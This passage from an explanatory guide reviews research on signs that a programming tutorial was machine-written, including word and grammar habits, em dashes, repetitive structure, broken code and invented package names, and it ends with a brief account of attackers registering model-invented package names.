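Models also differ from people in their grammar, which is harder to notice and remove than a favorite word. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison. The researchers collected 12,000 human-written texts, including blog posts, news and academic articles, and split about 1,000 words of each into two halves. They gave the first half to six models and asked the chat-style ones to continue for 500 words in the same style. They could then compare each continuation with what the human author wrote next.

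Software counted 66 features of grammar and style in 8,290 sets of texts. The models tuned to follow instructions, which included GPT-4o, differed from people in several ways:

- They used present participial clauses two to five times as often. An invented example is "The function reads the file, *returning a list of rows*."
- They used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, 1.5 to 2 times as often. "Perform the validation of the input" has one where "validate the input" has none.
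- They joined phrases with "and" more often, which may be part of why readers notice groups of three.
- GPT-4o used the passive voice without a named agent about half as often.

Differences in vocabulary were much larger. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used "camaraderie", "tapestry" and "intricate" more than 100 times as often as people did. But "camaraderie" is unlikely to appear in a tutorial on CSV files, while participial clauses can appear in a tutorial on any subject.

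A classifier using all 66 features mistook 4.2% of the models' texts for human ones and 9.8% of the human texts for a model's. Its "machine-generated" label therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10, the same as the invented sign used earlier. But the classifier used counts of all those features in passages of about 500 words, and a reader who notices two participial clauses has much less evidence.

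Later studies partly confirm the pattern. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) covers several genres, including how-to articles from wikiHow, the closest of its sources to tutorials. In these articles, every model tested used more participial clauses, more nominalizations and longer words than people did. The two grammatical features were also more common in the models' writing in the other genres, except in creative writing by the Qwen models.

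News is a counterexample. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,736 participial clauses in *New York Times*-style articles by humans and an average of 1,116 in those by models. The models used more relative clauses instead, 6,721 against 4,929. Participles help journalists pack a lot into a sentence, so frequent participial clauses can suggest a machine author in one genre and a human author in another.

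Light editing by a model can produce much of the same grammar as full generation. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with models had about 50% fewer pronouns than people's own essays, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when asked for only minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. People revising a text typically changed any such category by less than 5%. Impersonal, adjective-heavy prose may therefore come from an engineer who wrote the whole tutorial and asked a chatbot to tidy it.

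In scientific text, the differences can be slight. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* includes a statistical model that uses linguistic features to tell original texts from LLM-modified ones. Given one of each, the model would pick out the LLM-modified text about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Some habits are noticeable only when counted. Hardly any reader would stop at the phrase "one of the most", but in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) it is among the most common four-word sequences, with 2,787 uses in the models' text and 870 in the large human corpus.

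### Why models favor these words

Models probably don't overuse certain words just because those words are common in their training text. Juzek and Ward tested this explanation in 2024 on 21 words, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores", that had surged in PubMed and that GPT-3.5 overused. GPT-3.5 used most of them at far higher rates than those found in preprints, news text, Wikipedia and PubMed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the training text contained, but these sources are plausible samples of it.

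Another theory is that models overuse "delve" because of regional English. Companies often hire people in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria to rate a model's answers, and the word might be more common there. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in a collection of English from around the world. But the test was weak because most varieties had only about a million words, in which a word as rare as "delve" might appear once or not at all.

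The best-supported explanation for the overuse of these words is preference training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 from before and after this training. Both continued the same 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The later version used 814 words significantly more than the earlier one did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human writers had.

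Besides preference training, Meta taught the later version to follow instructions and added safety measures, so Juzek and Ward tested whether raters like the words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length on the same subject, one with many of the favored words and one with few. In the 4,039 ratings that passed quality checks, people chose the abstract with more favored words 52.4% of the time.

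That preference is real but small. The theory requires training to turn a slight preference into a strong habit, and the experiment did not test that step. The abstracts may also have differed in ways other than vocabulary. Raters seemed to dislike "nuanced", choosing the version with more favored words only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word. In the 2024 study, 201 participants in India similarly disliked abstracts that opened with "delve", perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots.

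Reinhart and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence for the same conclusion. The untuned versions of Llama 3 used most grammatical features about as often as people did, and the large deviations appeared in the tuned versions. So it is fairly well established that the habits come mainly from the later stages of training, but less certain that raters' taste in words causes them.

If so, the habits should change whenever a company changes its training, and they do. In Juzek and Ward's test abstracts, GPT-3.5 used "underscore" 18 times per million words and GPT-4o mini used it 1,365 times, while "delves" fell from 183 to 23. A reader who had learned to spot GPT-3.5 by "delves" would have been looking for the wrong word in GPT-4o mini's text.

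### The em dash

The em dash (—), which separates part of a sentence more strongly than a comma does, has become perhaps the most famous sign of machine-generated text. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) suggests one reason is that most keyboards have no key for it, so a person has to use a shortcut, a menu or autocorrect, while a model produces it as easily as a comma. Readers who never type the character can easily conclude that nobody does. It is also a single character, so anyone can search for it without knowing any grammar.

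That study reports that em dashes have become more common in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports the same for press releases from the US Congress between 2021 and 2025. As with "these", a rise across a whole genre does not show which texts are responsible.

In February and March 2026, Freeburg (*The Last Fingerprint*, 2026) asked 12 models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, then repeated the request with an instruction to write flowing prose without Markdown. Freeburg compared their essays with eight published human essays of criticism, journalism and technical writing. The table gives a selection of the results, in em dashes per 1,000 words.

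| Writer | Ordinary request | Told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eight human essays | 3.23 on average (0.33 to 17.12) | – |

Eight essays are too few to establish a normal human rate, but they show how widely people vary. The essay with the most em dashes had a higher rate than any model in the table, and the essay with the fewest had a lower rate than GPT-5.4. A post with ten em dashes per 1,000 words could come from GPT-4.1 or from a person who likes them, while a post with none could come from Llama, from Claude with one extra instruction, or from a person who never types them.

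Genre also matters. In October 2025, FlowingData quoted the then-current version of Wikipedia's guide, which compared models only with *nonprofessional* writing of the same genre. It noted that novelists have always used more em dashes than most people. FlowingData's author suspected that they had themselves shifted toward commas, so the em dash's reputation as a sign of machine writing may be changing how people write.

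For a long time ChatGPT kept producing em dashes even when users asked it not to. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would now obey a custom instruction to avoid them. The change did not remove em dashes from answers to users who gave no such instruction. Freeburg's results fit the announcement: when told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released before the change, still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words, while the later GPT-5.4 produced none. GPT-5.4 also used few when it was not told to avoid them. Freeburg takes this as a sign of deliberate tuning, which is plausible, but Altman's announcement was only about following instructions.

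There are several theories about why some models use so many em dashes. The older version of Wikipedia's guide attributed the habit to novels in the training text, and the software engineer Sean Goedecke has suggested digitized books from the 19th century, when em dashes were most popular. Freeburg proposes that the habit comes from Markdown. Technical sites supply a lot of training text, and in Markdown a hyphen or a row of hyphens marks a boundary, such as a new list item. A model that learns to mark boundaries this way may also do so in ordinary prose, where the em dash is the only such mark allowed. If so, telling the model to avoid Markdown would remove headings and bullets but leave the dashes.

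The evidence for this theory is thin. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 behaved as it predicts, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped nearly all their dashes along with the Markdown. Freeburg also compared Llama 3.1 before and after tuning. The untuned version produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, well below the human average, which hardly shows an existing tendency that later training could amplify. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters can attribute a high rate to Markdown and a low rate to later tuning. The differences between models do support the simpler conclusion that the rate depends largely on each company's tuning.

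Technical blogs have an innocent source of em dashes that most other writing lacks. Some publishing tools, including the document converter Pandoc with smart typography turned on, change consecutive hyphens into a dash. A programmer who types two or three hyphens may therefore publish an em dash without typing one. If the article's source file is public, a reader can check which characters the author typed.

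### Phrase highlighters

Software can search for these patterns more consistently than a reader can. In July 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, frustrated by another article full of "no fluff, no filler, no jargon", had Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 write a tool to mark such phrases. A user pastes in text or gives the address of a page, and the tool highlights matches for about ten patterns, including "no X, no Y" chains, "sit with that", "you already know" and several from Wikipedia's guide (Willison, 2026, *LLM cliché highlighter*).

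In Willison's screenshot, the tool flags the sentence "That loss is real and it's worth naming" for two matches, "is real and" and "worth naming". It doesn't give a probability that a model wrote the sentence, and it has no basis for one, because a person could type the same words and get the same matches.

A tutorial could easily trigger the highlighter. "No database, no build step, no account" has the form of a chain, but it may be an accurate list of what the reader doesn't need. A model told to avoid clichés could also produce a page without a single match. The highlighter is more useful to writers looking for tired phrases in their own drafts, where it doesn't matter who wrote them.

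Willison gives no likelihood ratio for the matches. A quick check for a single blogger is to run the tool on their posts from before November 2022. If those contain just as many "no X, no Y" chains, the chains in the new post are probably the blogger's own.

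## Repeated openings, uniform sections and the list-then-code layout

Some tutorials arouse suspicion before the reader has finished a sentence, because every section has the same shape. The suspicion usually rests on one of three signs:

- Repeated openings: several paragraphs or sections begin with the same words or the same construction. In the extreme case, a whole paragraph appears twice.
- Uniform sections: the sections are about equally long and cover the same kinds of points in the same order.
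- The list-then-code layout: each section has a heading, a short explanation, a bulleted list, a code block and a closing summary.

An invented section with the list-then-code layout might look like this:

> **Sorting the rows**
>
> Sorting puts the largest sales at the top.
>
> - `key` chooses the column to sort by.
> - `reverse=True` puts the highest value first.
>
> ```python
> rows.sort(key=lambda row: float(row["total"]), reverse=True)
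> ```
>
> The rows are now in order of sales.

There is nothing odd about one such section. Readers become suspicious when nine more follow in exactly the same form.

### Counting repeated openings

Suppose the ten sections of a tutorial on CSV files begin with these sentences:

1. To open the file, we use `open`.
2. To read the header, we use `next`.
3. To skip blank rows, we use a condition.
4. To convert the price, we use `float`.
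5. Dates take more care.
6. To sort the rows, we use `sorted`.
7. To find the total, we use `sum`.
8. Large files need a different approach.
9. To save the result, we use `csv.writer`.
10. To draw the chart, we use Matplotlib.

Eight of the ten sections open with a sentence of the form "To …, we use …". No two start with the same three words, so a search for repeated openings would miss the pattern. Six of the eight also start with the same four parts of speech: "to", a verb, "the" and a singular noun. The other two, sections 3 and 6, differ only because "blank" is an adjective and "rows" is plural.

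The official Python tutorial, written by people, also repeats its openings. Its Python 3.10 edition came out in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT. In the chapter "Brief Tour of the Standard Library", which introduces Python's built-in modules, six of the first ten sections open with "The … module", as in "The glob module provides", and two others begin with "Common".

| Sections that share this with another section | Invented tutorial | Python chapter |
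|---|---|---|
| First word | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| First three words | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| First four parts of speech | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Form of the opening | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The human chapter is almost as repetitive as the invented tutorial because nearly every section introduces a module. All ten sections also put a short explanation before a code example. One chapter on a subject that lends itself to repetition can't show how common these patterns are in human tutorials, but it does show that a person can write a tutorial with a high count.

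People rarely repeat a whole paragraph on purpose, although installation guides sometimes repeat instructions for Windows and macOS. The author may have pasted a chatbot's reply twice, or pasted two replies to the same request. But people also paste their own paragraphs twice, and a website may insert the same notice into every section. An exact copy therefore shows little more than careless editing. Two paragraphs that make the same point in different words are slightly better evidence of two chatbot replies, although forgetting to delete an old draft would have the same result.

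### Syntactic templates

Researchers use parts of speech to find repetition that a search for identical words would miss. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". The phrases share only the word "a", but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

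A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs at least a set number of times in a collection of texts. The researchers looked for sequences of four to eight words or punctuation marks and kept the 100 most frequent. They then measured repetition in three ways:

- The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template.
- Templates per token is the average number of templates in a text divided by the average number of words.
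- The compression ratio is the size of the part-of-speech sequence divided by its size after compression. Repetitive sequences compress better, so a higher ratio means more repetition.

The table compares human-written summaries with those of nine models on three tasks, using templates of length six.

| Task | Template rate, human | Template rate, models | Templates per token, human | Templates per token, models |
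|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing film reviews | 46.4% | 89.2–99.6% | 0.040 | 0.041–0.151 |
| Summarizing news | 36.0% | 83.2–97.4% | 0.013 | 0.024–0.042 |
| Medical evidence reviews | 83.3% | 67.0–99.7% | 0.049 | 0.011–0.052 |

The gap is large for films and news but almost disappears for medical reviews, where the models averaged 88.3%. That gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. Shaib and colleagues attribute this to how formulaic the genre is. Relative to length, human medical reviews contained more templates than reviews from seven of the nine models. Tutorials also follow strong conventions, so they may well resemble the medical reviews more than the film summaries.

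Longer texts also have more chances to contain a template. The full news articles, written by journalists, had a template rate of 98.4%, compared with 36.0% for the short human summaries, so almost any full-length tutorial would probably contain a template. Even for films, GPT-4o's rate of 0.041 templates per token was barely higher than the human rate of 0.040. The researchers don't claim that templates can identify machine-generated text.

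The templates seem to come from the text a model is first trained on. In tests on OLMo, a model whose training text is public, about 75% of its templates were among the most common sequences in a large sample of that text, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. OLMo had learned them by its first saved version, long before anyone tuned it to follow instructions. Changing how randomly it picks its words made little difference, with 95.8% to 97.8% of its film summaries containing a template. The templates therefore seem to have a different origin from favored words like "delve", which come mainly from later training.

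### Texts that follow the same order

Two tutorials can share a plan without sharing any sentence patterns. *QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu et al., 2025) compares plans by dividing each text into short segments and having GPT-4o write the questions each segment answers, leaving out names and other details. By this measure, two texts have a similar structure if each answers the questions written for the other.

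Obituaries that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote for different people were more alike in structure than *New York Times* obituaries were. In another test, one prompt asked for a story in which the head of NASA tells the incoming president why the flat Earth is a secret, and a second prompt replaced the flat Earth with an Earth at the center of the solar system. Gemini gave both stories nearly the same plot, in which an official briefs the leader, explains the deception and reflects on the burden of preventing chaos.

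The study included only ten human texts, which averaged 1,216 words, compared with 455 for the models' texts. Blog posts were the study's closest genre to tutorials, but models wrote all of them.

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger human sample of 1,039 short opinion essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and asked five models to answer the same questions. Another model then labeled each paragraph by its role, such as supporting a claim or proposing a solution. After a supporting paragraph, the models moved on to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people. People more often added further support (50.5% against 36.0%). Longer essays from the *Boston Review* showed the same difference. Asking the models to vary their argument and its flow changed the order only slightly.

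A tutorial writer has less freedom to choose the order of the material than an opinion essayist does. A reader has to install a package before importing it, and import it before calling its functions, so human and machine-generated tutorials on the same task may follow the same order.

### How much Markdown chatbots use

The amount of Markdown in chatbots' answers varies between models. In the essay experiment described earlier for em dashes, Freeburg also counted headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists. GPT-4.1 used 6.27 of these per 1,000 words, GPT-4o used 5.38 and Claude Opus 4.6 used 0.96, while GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B used none. When instructed to write plain prose, 11 of the 12 models used none. A tutorial without lists could therefore easily come from a chatbot.

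Models also differ in how they use Markdown. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced the text of chatbot answers with "xxx", leaving only formatting such as headings, bold type, lists and code blocks. A classifier trained on what remained identified which of five chatbots had written an answer 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. ChatGPT tended to put the key points of a numbered list in bold, whereas Claude used plainer lists and often no headings or bold type. Chatbots apparently don't share a single layout that a reader could learn to recognize.

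Neither study measured how much Markdown human writers use, so neither gives a likelihood ratio. Wikipedia volunteers find the sign useful, and Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing lists Markdown among the most common signs of new AI text as of October 2026. This is weak evidence that the sign is useful on programming blogs, where Markdown is normal.

### Causes with and without evidence

The list-then-code layout has the best-supported explanation. Preference training usually uses a reward model, a program that learns from human choices to predict which of two answers people would prefer. If people slightly prefer lists, the reward model may learn to rate lists higher, and the chatbot may then learn to produce them.

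Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested these steps in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed all examples with lists from a set of preference data and trained a reward model on the rest. When two versions of an answer differed only in whether they used a list, the model scored the list version higher 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the list won, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised that to 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs favoring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

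The researchers then used several reward models to train a version of Llama 3 that already used plenty of lists and bold type. After training, the model used them more, even with the reward model that had seen no added examples. So training can turn a weak preference into a strong habit, a step Juzek and Ward did not test in their experiment on favored words.

The preference for lists also appears in ordinary data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used collection. When only one of two answers had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In a separate test with rewritten answers, preference models chose the list version 89.5% of the time. Reward models disagreed with people about lists in about 15% of cases, the lowest rate for any feature examined. If readers like lists, human authors have a reason to use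 them too.

Developers can evidently tune a model to use less formatting as well as more. Freeburg found 28 Markdown features in 8,186 words from an untuned Llama 3.1 model, but only five in 9,241 words from the tuned version.

The other explanations have less evidence behind them.

| Possible cause | Sign it could produce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards lists and bold type | List-then-code layout | Demonstrated in experiments, though the effect varies by model |
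| Sentence patterns common in the training text | Repeated openings | Strong association in one model, OLMo |
| An author pastes a chatbot's Markdown reply into a blog | List-then-code layout | Researchers have measured the formatting, but not how often authors paste it |
| An author requests each section separately | Repeated openings, uniform sections | Conjecture |
| An author pastes a reply twice | Duplicated paragraphs | Conjecture |

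The repetition could plausibly come from requesting each section separately, because the author would probably send nearly the same prompt each time, changing only the topic. A model that can't see the earlier sections also can't avoid repeating their openings. The near-identical NASA stories show that similar prompts can produce texts with similar plans. But they don't show that tutorial authors request sections separately, or that doing so leads to more repetition than requesting the whole tutorial at once.

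### House styles that require the same layout

Many publishers ask human authors for the features that readers find suspicious. DigitalOcean, a cloud-hosting company with a large library of tutorials, has long given its authors a template with an introduction, prerequisites, numbered steps and a conclusion. Each step starts by explaining what the reader will do and why, then gives the commands and leads into the next step. Google's style guide for developer documentation recommends an introductory sentence before most lists and code samples. An author who follows this advice closely will produce uniform sections without using a model.

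Search optimization has a similar effect. Yoast SEO, a popular add-on for the blogging software WordPress, flags long stretches of text without a subheading, which encourages sections of similar length. It also flags three sentences in a row that begin with the same word. Posts that people write with the tool may therefore have unusually even sections but unusually varied sentence openings.

Reference documentation is more uniform still. Unix manual pages have used fixed headings such as NAME, SYNOPSIS and DESCRIPTION since the 1970s, so readers can find the same information in the same place for every command. A tutorial that lists a program's options may borrow this form.

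How strongly a layout suggests machine generation therefore depends on the site. As an invented example, suppose 30% of tutorials are machine-generated, and 60% of those use the list-then-code layout. On a site whose house style leads half of its human authors to use it too, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and a tutorial with that layout has a 34% chance of being machine-generated. On a personal blog network where only 5% of human posts use it, the ratio is 12 and the chance is 84%. Readers can roughly estimate the human share for a real site from its posts from before ChatGPT.

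### Repetition as a fault in the writing

Readers may also object to repetition because it makes a text tedious, whoever wrote it. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 people from fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text "slop", a popular term for low-quality AI content. Seven mentioned repetition and two mentioned a templated style. The researchers grouped both under "structure", one of their seven categories of fault.

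Three professional copy-editors then marked such faults in news articles and short answers to search queries. Structure was the most common category, with a prevalence of 74.5%, but the editors agreed on it least. Their agreement score was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If professionals with written definitions and several rounds of training disagree this much, two readers may easily disagree over whether a tutorial looks templated.

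Structural faults helped predict whether the editors called a search answer slop, but they didn't help with news articles. A tutorial is closer in purpose to a search answer, but the answers averaged only 55 words, so the comparison is loose.

"Slop" in this study was a judgment of quality. Shaib and colleagues stress that human writing can read as slop and that some machine-generated text does not. Their news collection included human articles, and annotators marked several faults in one that they give as an example. A reader who finds a tutorial repetitive has a good reason to stop reading it, but needs other evidence to decide who wrote it.

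### The Code2Doc filter

One research project turned complete, orderly documentation into a formal sign of machine authorship. Karaman and Akarsu (2025), in *Code2Doc*, collected functions and their documentation from more than 30 widely used open-source projects in order to train models to write documentation. They wanted to identify descriptions that a model had already written, so they gave each description points for four features:

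| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Phrases typical of chatbots | 0.3 |
| Unusually uniform formatting or repetitive section order | 0.2 |
| At least four of five standard sections | 0.2 |
| Generic language | 0.1 |

The five standard sections are a description, the parameters, the return value, the possible errors and examples. The program adds up the points, caps the total at 1 and flags a description as potentially AI-generated if the total reaches a threshold. The paper calls this threshold conservative but does not state its value.

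A description with complete sections in a uniform order scores 0.4 even if it contains no chatbot phrases, but many projects ask for such descriptions. The pandas data library, one of the larger sources in the collection, uses a documentation format with standard headings for parameters, return values and examples. Java's documentation conventions call for an entry for every parameter, even an obvious one, and 61.4% of the collection is in Java. These conventions also encourage both of the two structural features, so counting both partly counts the same evidence twice.

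An earlier stage of the selection adds to the problem because it favored orderly documentation, which Karaman and Akarsu later treated as suspicious if it was very orderly. In that earlier stage, they scored each description for qualities that included completeness, coverage of parameters and return values, and consistent structure, and kept only those with at least 6 out of 10.

The filter flagged 387 of the 13,358 remaining descriptions, or 2.9%. This is the share of descriptions that met the rules, which is not necessarily the share that a model wrote. Karaman and Akarsu had no descriptions of known authorship to check against, and they acknowledge that they cannot calculate the false positive or false negative rate. They nevertheless take the low figure as support for their methods. The correction formula from the first section shows how many different situations would produce the same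 2.9%:

| Assumed true positive rate | Assumed false positive rate | Machine-generated share | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 2% | 1.9% | 32% |
| 50% | 0% | 5.8% | 100% |
| 10% | 1% | 21% | 73% |
| 10% | 0% | 29% | 100% |

Every flag is a mistake in the first row, while in the last row every flag is correct but the filter misses nine out of ten machine-generated descriptions. The 2.9% figure alone is not evidence for one row over another.

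The missing error rates would not be hard to estimate. Several of the projects, including pandas and Google's Guava library, are much older than ChatGPT and have public edit histories. Researchers could run the filter on descriptions last edited before November 2022, where nearly every flag would be a false positive. To estimate the true positive rate, they could have several models document the same functions and count how many of those descriptions the filter flags.

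## Missing functions, invented packages and steps that fail

Some suspicious features of a tutorial appear only when somebody follows the code. A snippet may call a function that the tutorial never defines, or use a variable that had a different name two snippets earlier. It may import a package that doesn't exist, or pass an option that the installed version of a library rejects. The tutorial may also show output that the code can't produce, or put a comment such as "your code here" in place of the difficult part.

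Two readers who check for one of these faults will usually agree on whether it is there, whereas they will rarely agree on whether a tutorial's style is templated. But people make all of these mistakes too, so a fault doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote the tutorial.

### Tracing each name in a short tutorial

The invented tutorial below adds up sales by region. Its data file has three rows, with sales of 120.50 and 99.50 in the North and 80.00 in the South.

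> First, load and tidy the data.
>
> ```python
> import pandas as pd
> from salesplotter import bar_chart
>
> df = pd.read_csv("sales.csv", error_bad_lines=False)
> df = clean_rows(df)
> ```
>
> Next, add up the sales in each region.
>
> ```python
> totals = sales.groupby("region")["total"].sum()
> print(totals)
> ```
>
> This prints:
>
> ```text
> North    220.0
> South     85.0
> ```
>
> Finally, draw a chart and save the report.
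>
> ```python
> def save_report(totals):
>     # your code here
>     pass
>
> bar_chart(totals)
> save_report(totals)
> ```

A reader can check the code by going through it in order and finding where each name is defined or imported. An imported package, such as `salesplotter`, might not exist on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

| Name | Where it comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
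| `pd` | The pandas library, in the first line | Works |
| `bar_chart` | `salesplotter`, which isn't on PyPI | The import fails |
| `error_bad_lines` | pandas versions before 2.0 | Newer versions reject the option |
| `df` | The line that reads the file | Works once the option is gone |
| `clean_rows` | Nowhere | Python reports an undefined name |
| `sales` | Nowhere, because the table is called `df` | Python reports an undefined name |
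| `totals` | The second snippet | Works once `sales` is fixed |
| `save_report` | The last snippet | Runs but saves nothing |

The South has a single sale of 80.00, so the total of 85.0 shown in the output is wrong unless the missing `clean_rows` changes the figures. The output is also missing the column's name and data type, which pandas would print around the two totals, but authors often trim such lines.

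Running the code would reveal these problems one at a time, because Python stops at the first error. The reader would have to fix the import, the option, `clean_rows` and `sales` before seeing any totals. Even then, the program could run to the end without doing what the tutorial promised, because `save_report` would finish without an error.

A human engineer could have written every line of this. The option `error_bad_lines` worked until pandas 2.0 removed it in April 2023. The author may have renamed `sales` to `df` in the first snippet and forgotten to change the second. `clean_rows` may be in the project's repository, `salesplotter` may be a private company package, and the empty function may be an exercise for the reader.

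Authors often leave out helper functions on purpose. A tutorial about grouping data would be harder to follow if it began with 40 lines of cleaning code. Careful authors explain what the helper does or link to it, so a missing function with neither is more suspicious.

### How a model produces these faults

After writing a line that reads a file, a model may well add a call to a function like `clean_rows`, because many programs in its training text have one. Those programs often define the function in another file, and nothing in the prediction process ensures that the model will define it too. Unless the model can run code, it also predicts the printed output like any other text, without calculating it.

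Missing information makes the problem worse. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, gave GPT-3.5 short descriptions of functions from real projects and asked it to write the code. In a sample of 200 results, about 14% were skeletons with comments like "replace with your implementation", generally where the description left out details. Some answers used classes that might not exist, such as an error class that would work only if the user had already defined it. Unlike the original programmers, the model did not have access to the rest of the project. A chatbot lacks similar context when an author asks it for one step of a tutorial without showing it the others.

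A variable could also change its name between snippets because the writer combined several model answers. In *Look Before You Prompt, and After*, Bhat, Bui and Guo (2026) analyzed interviews with 17 technical writers who use language models and found that they need help assembling tutorials from several answers. If the table is named `df` in one answer and `sales` in the next, the writer has to notice. People who write without a model also have trouble keeping a tutorial consistent, since a change to a program may require changes to the explanation, the snippets taken from it and the output.

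An outdated option probably comes from old training text. A model trained on years of pandas 1 code may keep writing it after pandas 2 is released, but a human author may do the same out of habit.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found reports of wrong library calls, errors with variables and incomplete functions. The review shows that models make these mistakes, but it can't show how often they occur in published tutorials, where an author has had a chance to correct them.

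### Invented packages

Researchers have measured invented packages, which they call package hallucinations, more thoroughly than any other fault in the example. They count them by checking the names a model gives against PyPI or npm, the equivalent registry for JavaScript.

The best-known study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), dates from the GPT-4 era. The 16 models it tested produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts came from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. A model wrote the other half by turning descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks.

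The researchers collected package names by looking for installation commands in the answers, asking the same model which packages its code needed, and asking it which packages the original task needed. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 440,445 (19.7%) were in neither registry. The average rate of missing names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

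These are shares of the packages that models named, not shares of answers with an invented package. Only 7% of the answers contained an installation command, so most of the names came from the follow-up questions. A developer who asks a chatbot how to fix a failed import would see such names, but the names might never appear in a published tutorial.

Models often repeat an invented package name when given the same prompt again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the model gave the same false name all ten times, and in 39% it never gave it again. An author who asks the chatbot a second time may get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation. All 16 models also invented more Python packages for prompts about recently popular topics, which fits the idea that outdated training text is part of the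 cause.

The newest measurements, in Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), use the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Churilov collected 199,840 answers in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist when the model named them. The table shows the share of answers with at least one such package, which is closer to what a tutorial reader would see.

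| Model | Python answers | JavaScript answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.15% | 0.69% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.11% | 0.60% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.88% | 1.11% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.68% | 0.81% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.85% | 0.59% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Spracklen and colleagues had already published these prompts, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low.

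DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, did about as well as the commercial models, so the gap between leading open and commercial models has closed. Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models, some of them very small, did not exist.

At the rates in the table, invented packages are so rare that their absence is almost no evidence that a person wrote the tutorial. The same is true of leftover chatbot text. An invented package could be strong evidence of machine generation, because people have usually installed the packages they write about. No study here measures how often human tutorials name packages that never existed, so the likelihood ratio is unknown.

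### Packages that only seem invented

Searching PyPI for the name in an import statement can make a correct tutorial look wrong, because that name can differ from the name of the package that supplies it. For example, PyYAML is imported as `yaml`, and `opencv-python` is imported as `cv2`.

Earlier versions of Churilov's study had this problem. They attributed 1,394 mentions of invented packages to Claude Haiku 4.5, but 189 of those were correct imports of real packages under another name. Removing these and making other corrections lowered the count to 1,098. An earlier list of names that all five models supposedly invented also included 26 that came only from correct import statements.

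Modules that come with Python cause similar errors. A reader doesn't need to install `csv`, so its absence from a list of packages isn't evidence that it was invented. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, counting such built-in modules as missing packages would have raised the rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

Packages can also disappear after an author has used them. Churilov found 15 npm names in the models' answers that belonged to packages that had since been withdrawn. A human-written tutorial from before the withdrawal would now seem to recommend a package that never existed.

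An invented package name can also become real, because anybody can register an unused name. Attackers may upload malware under names that models tend to invent, a tactic known as slopsquatting. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models gave them, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later, including one whose package contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed.

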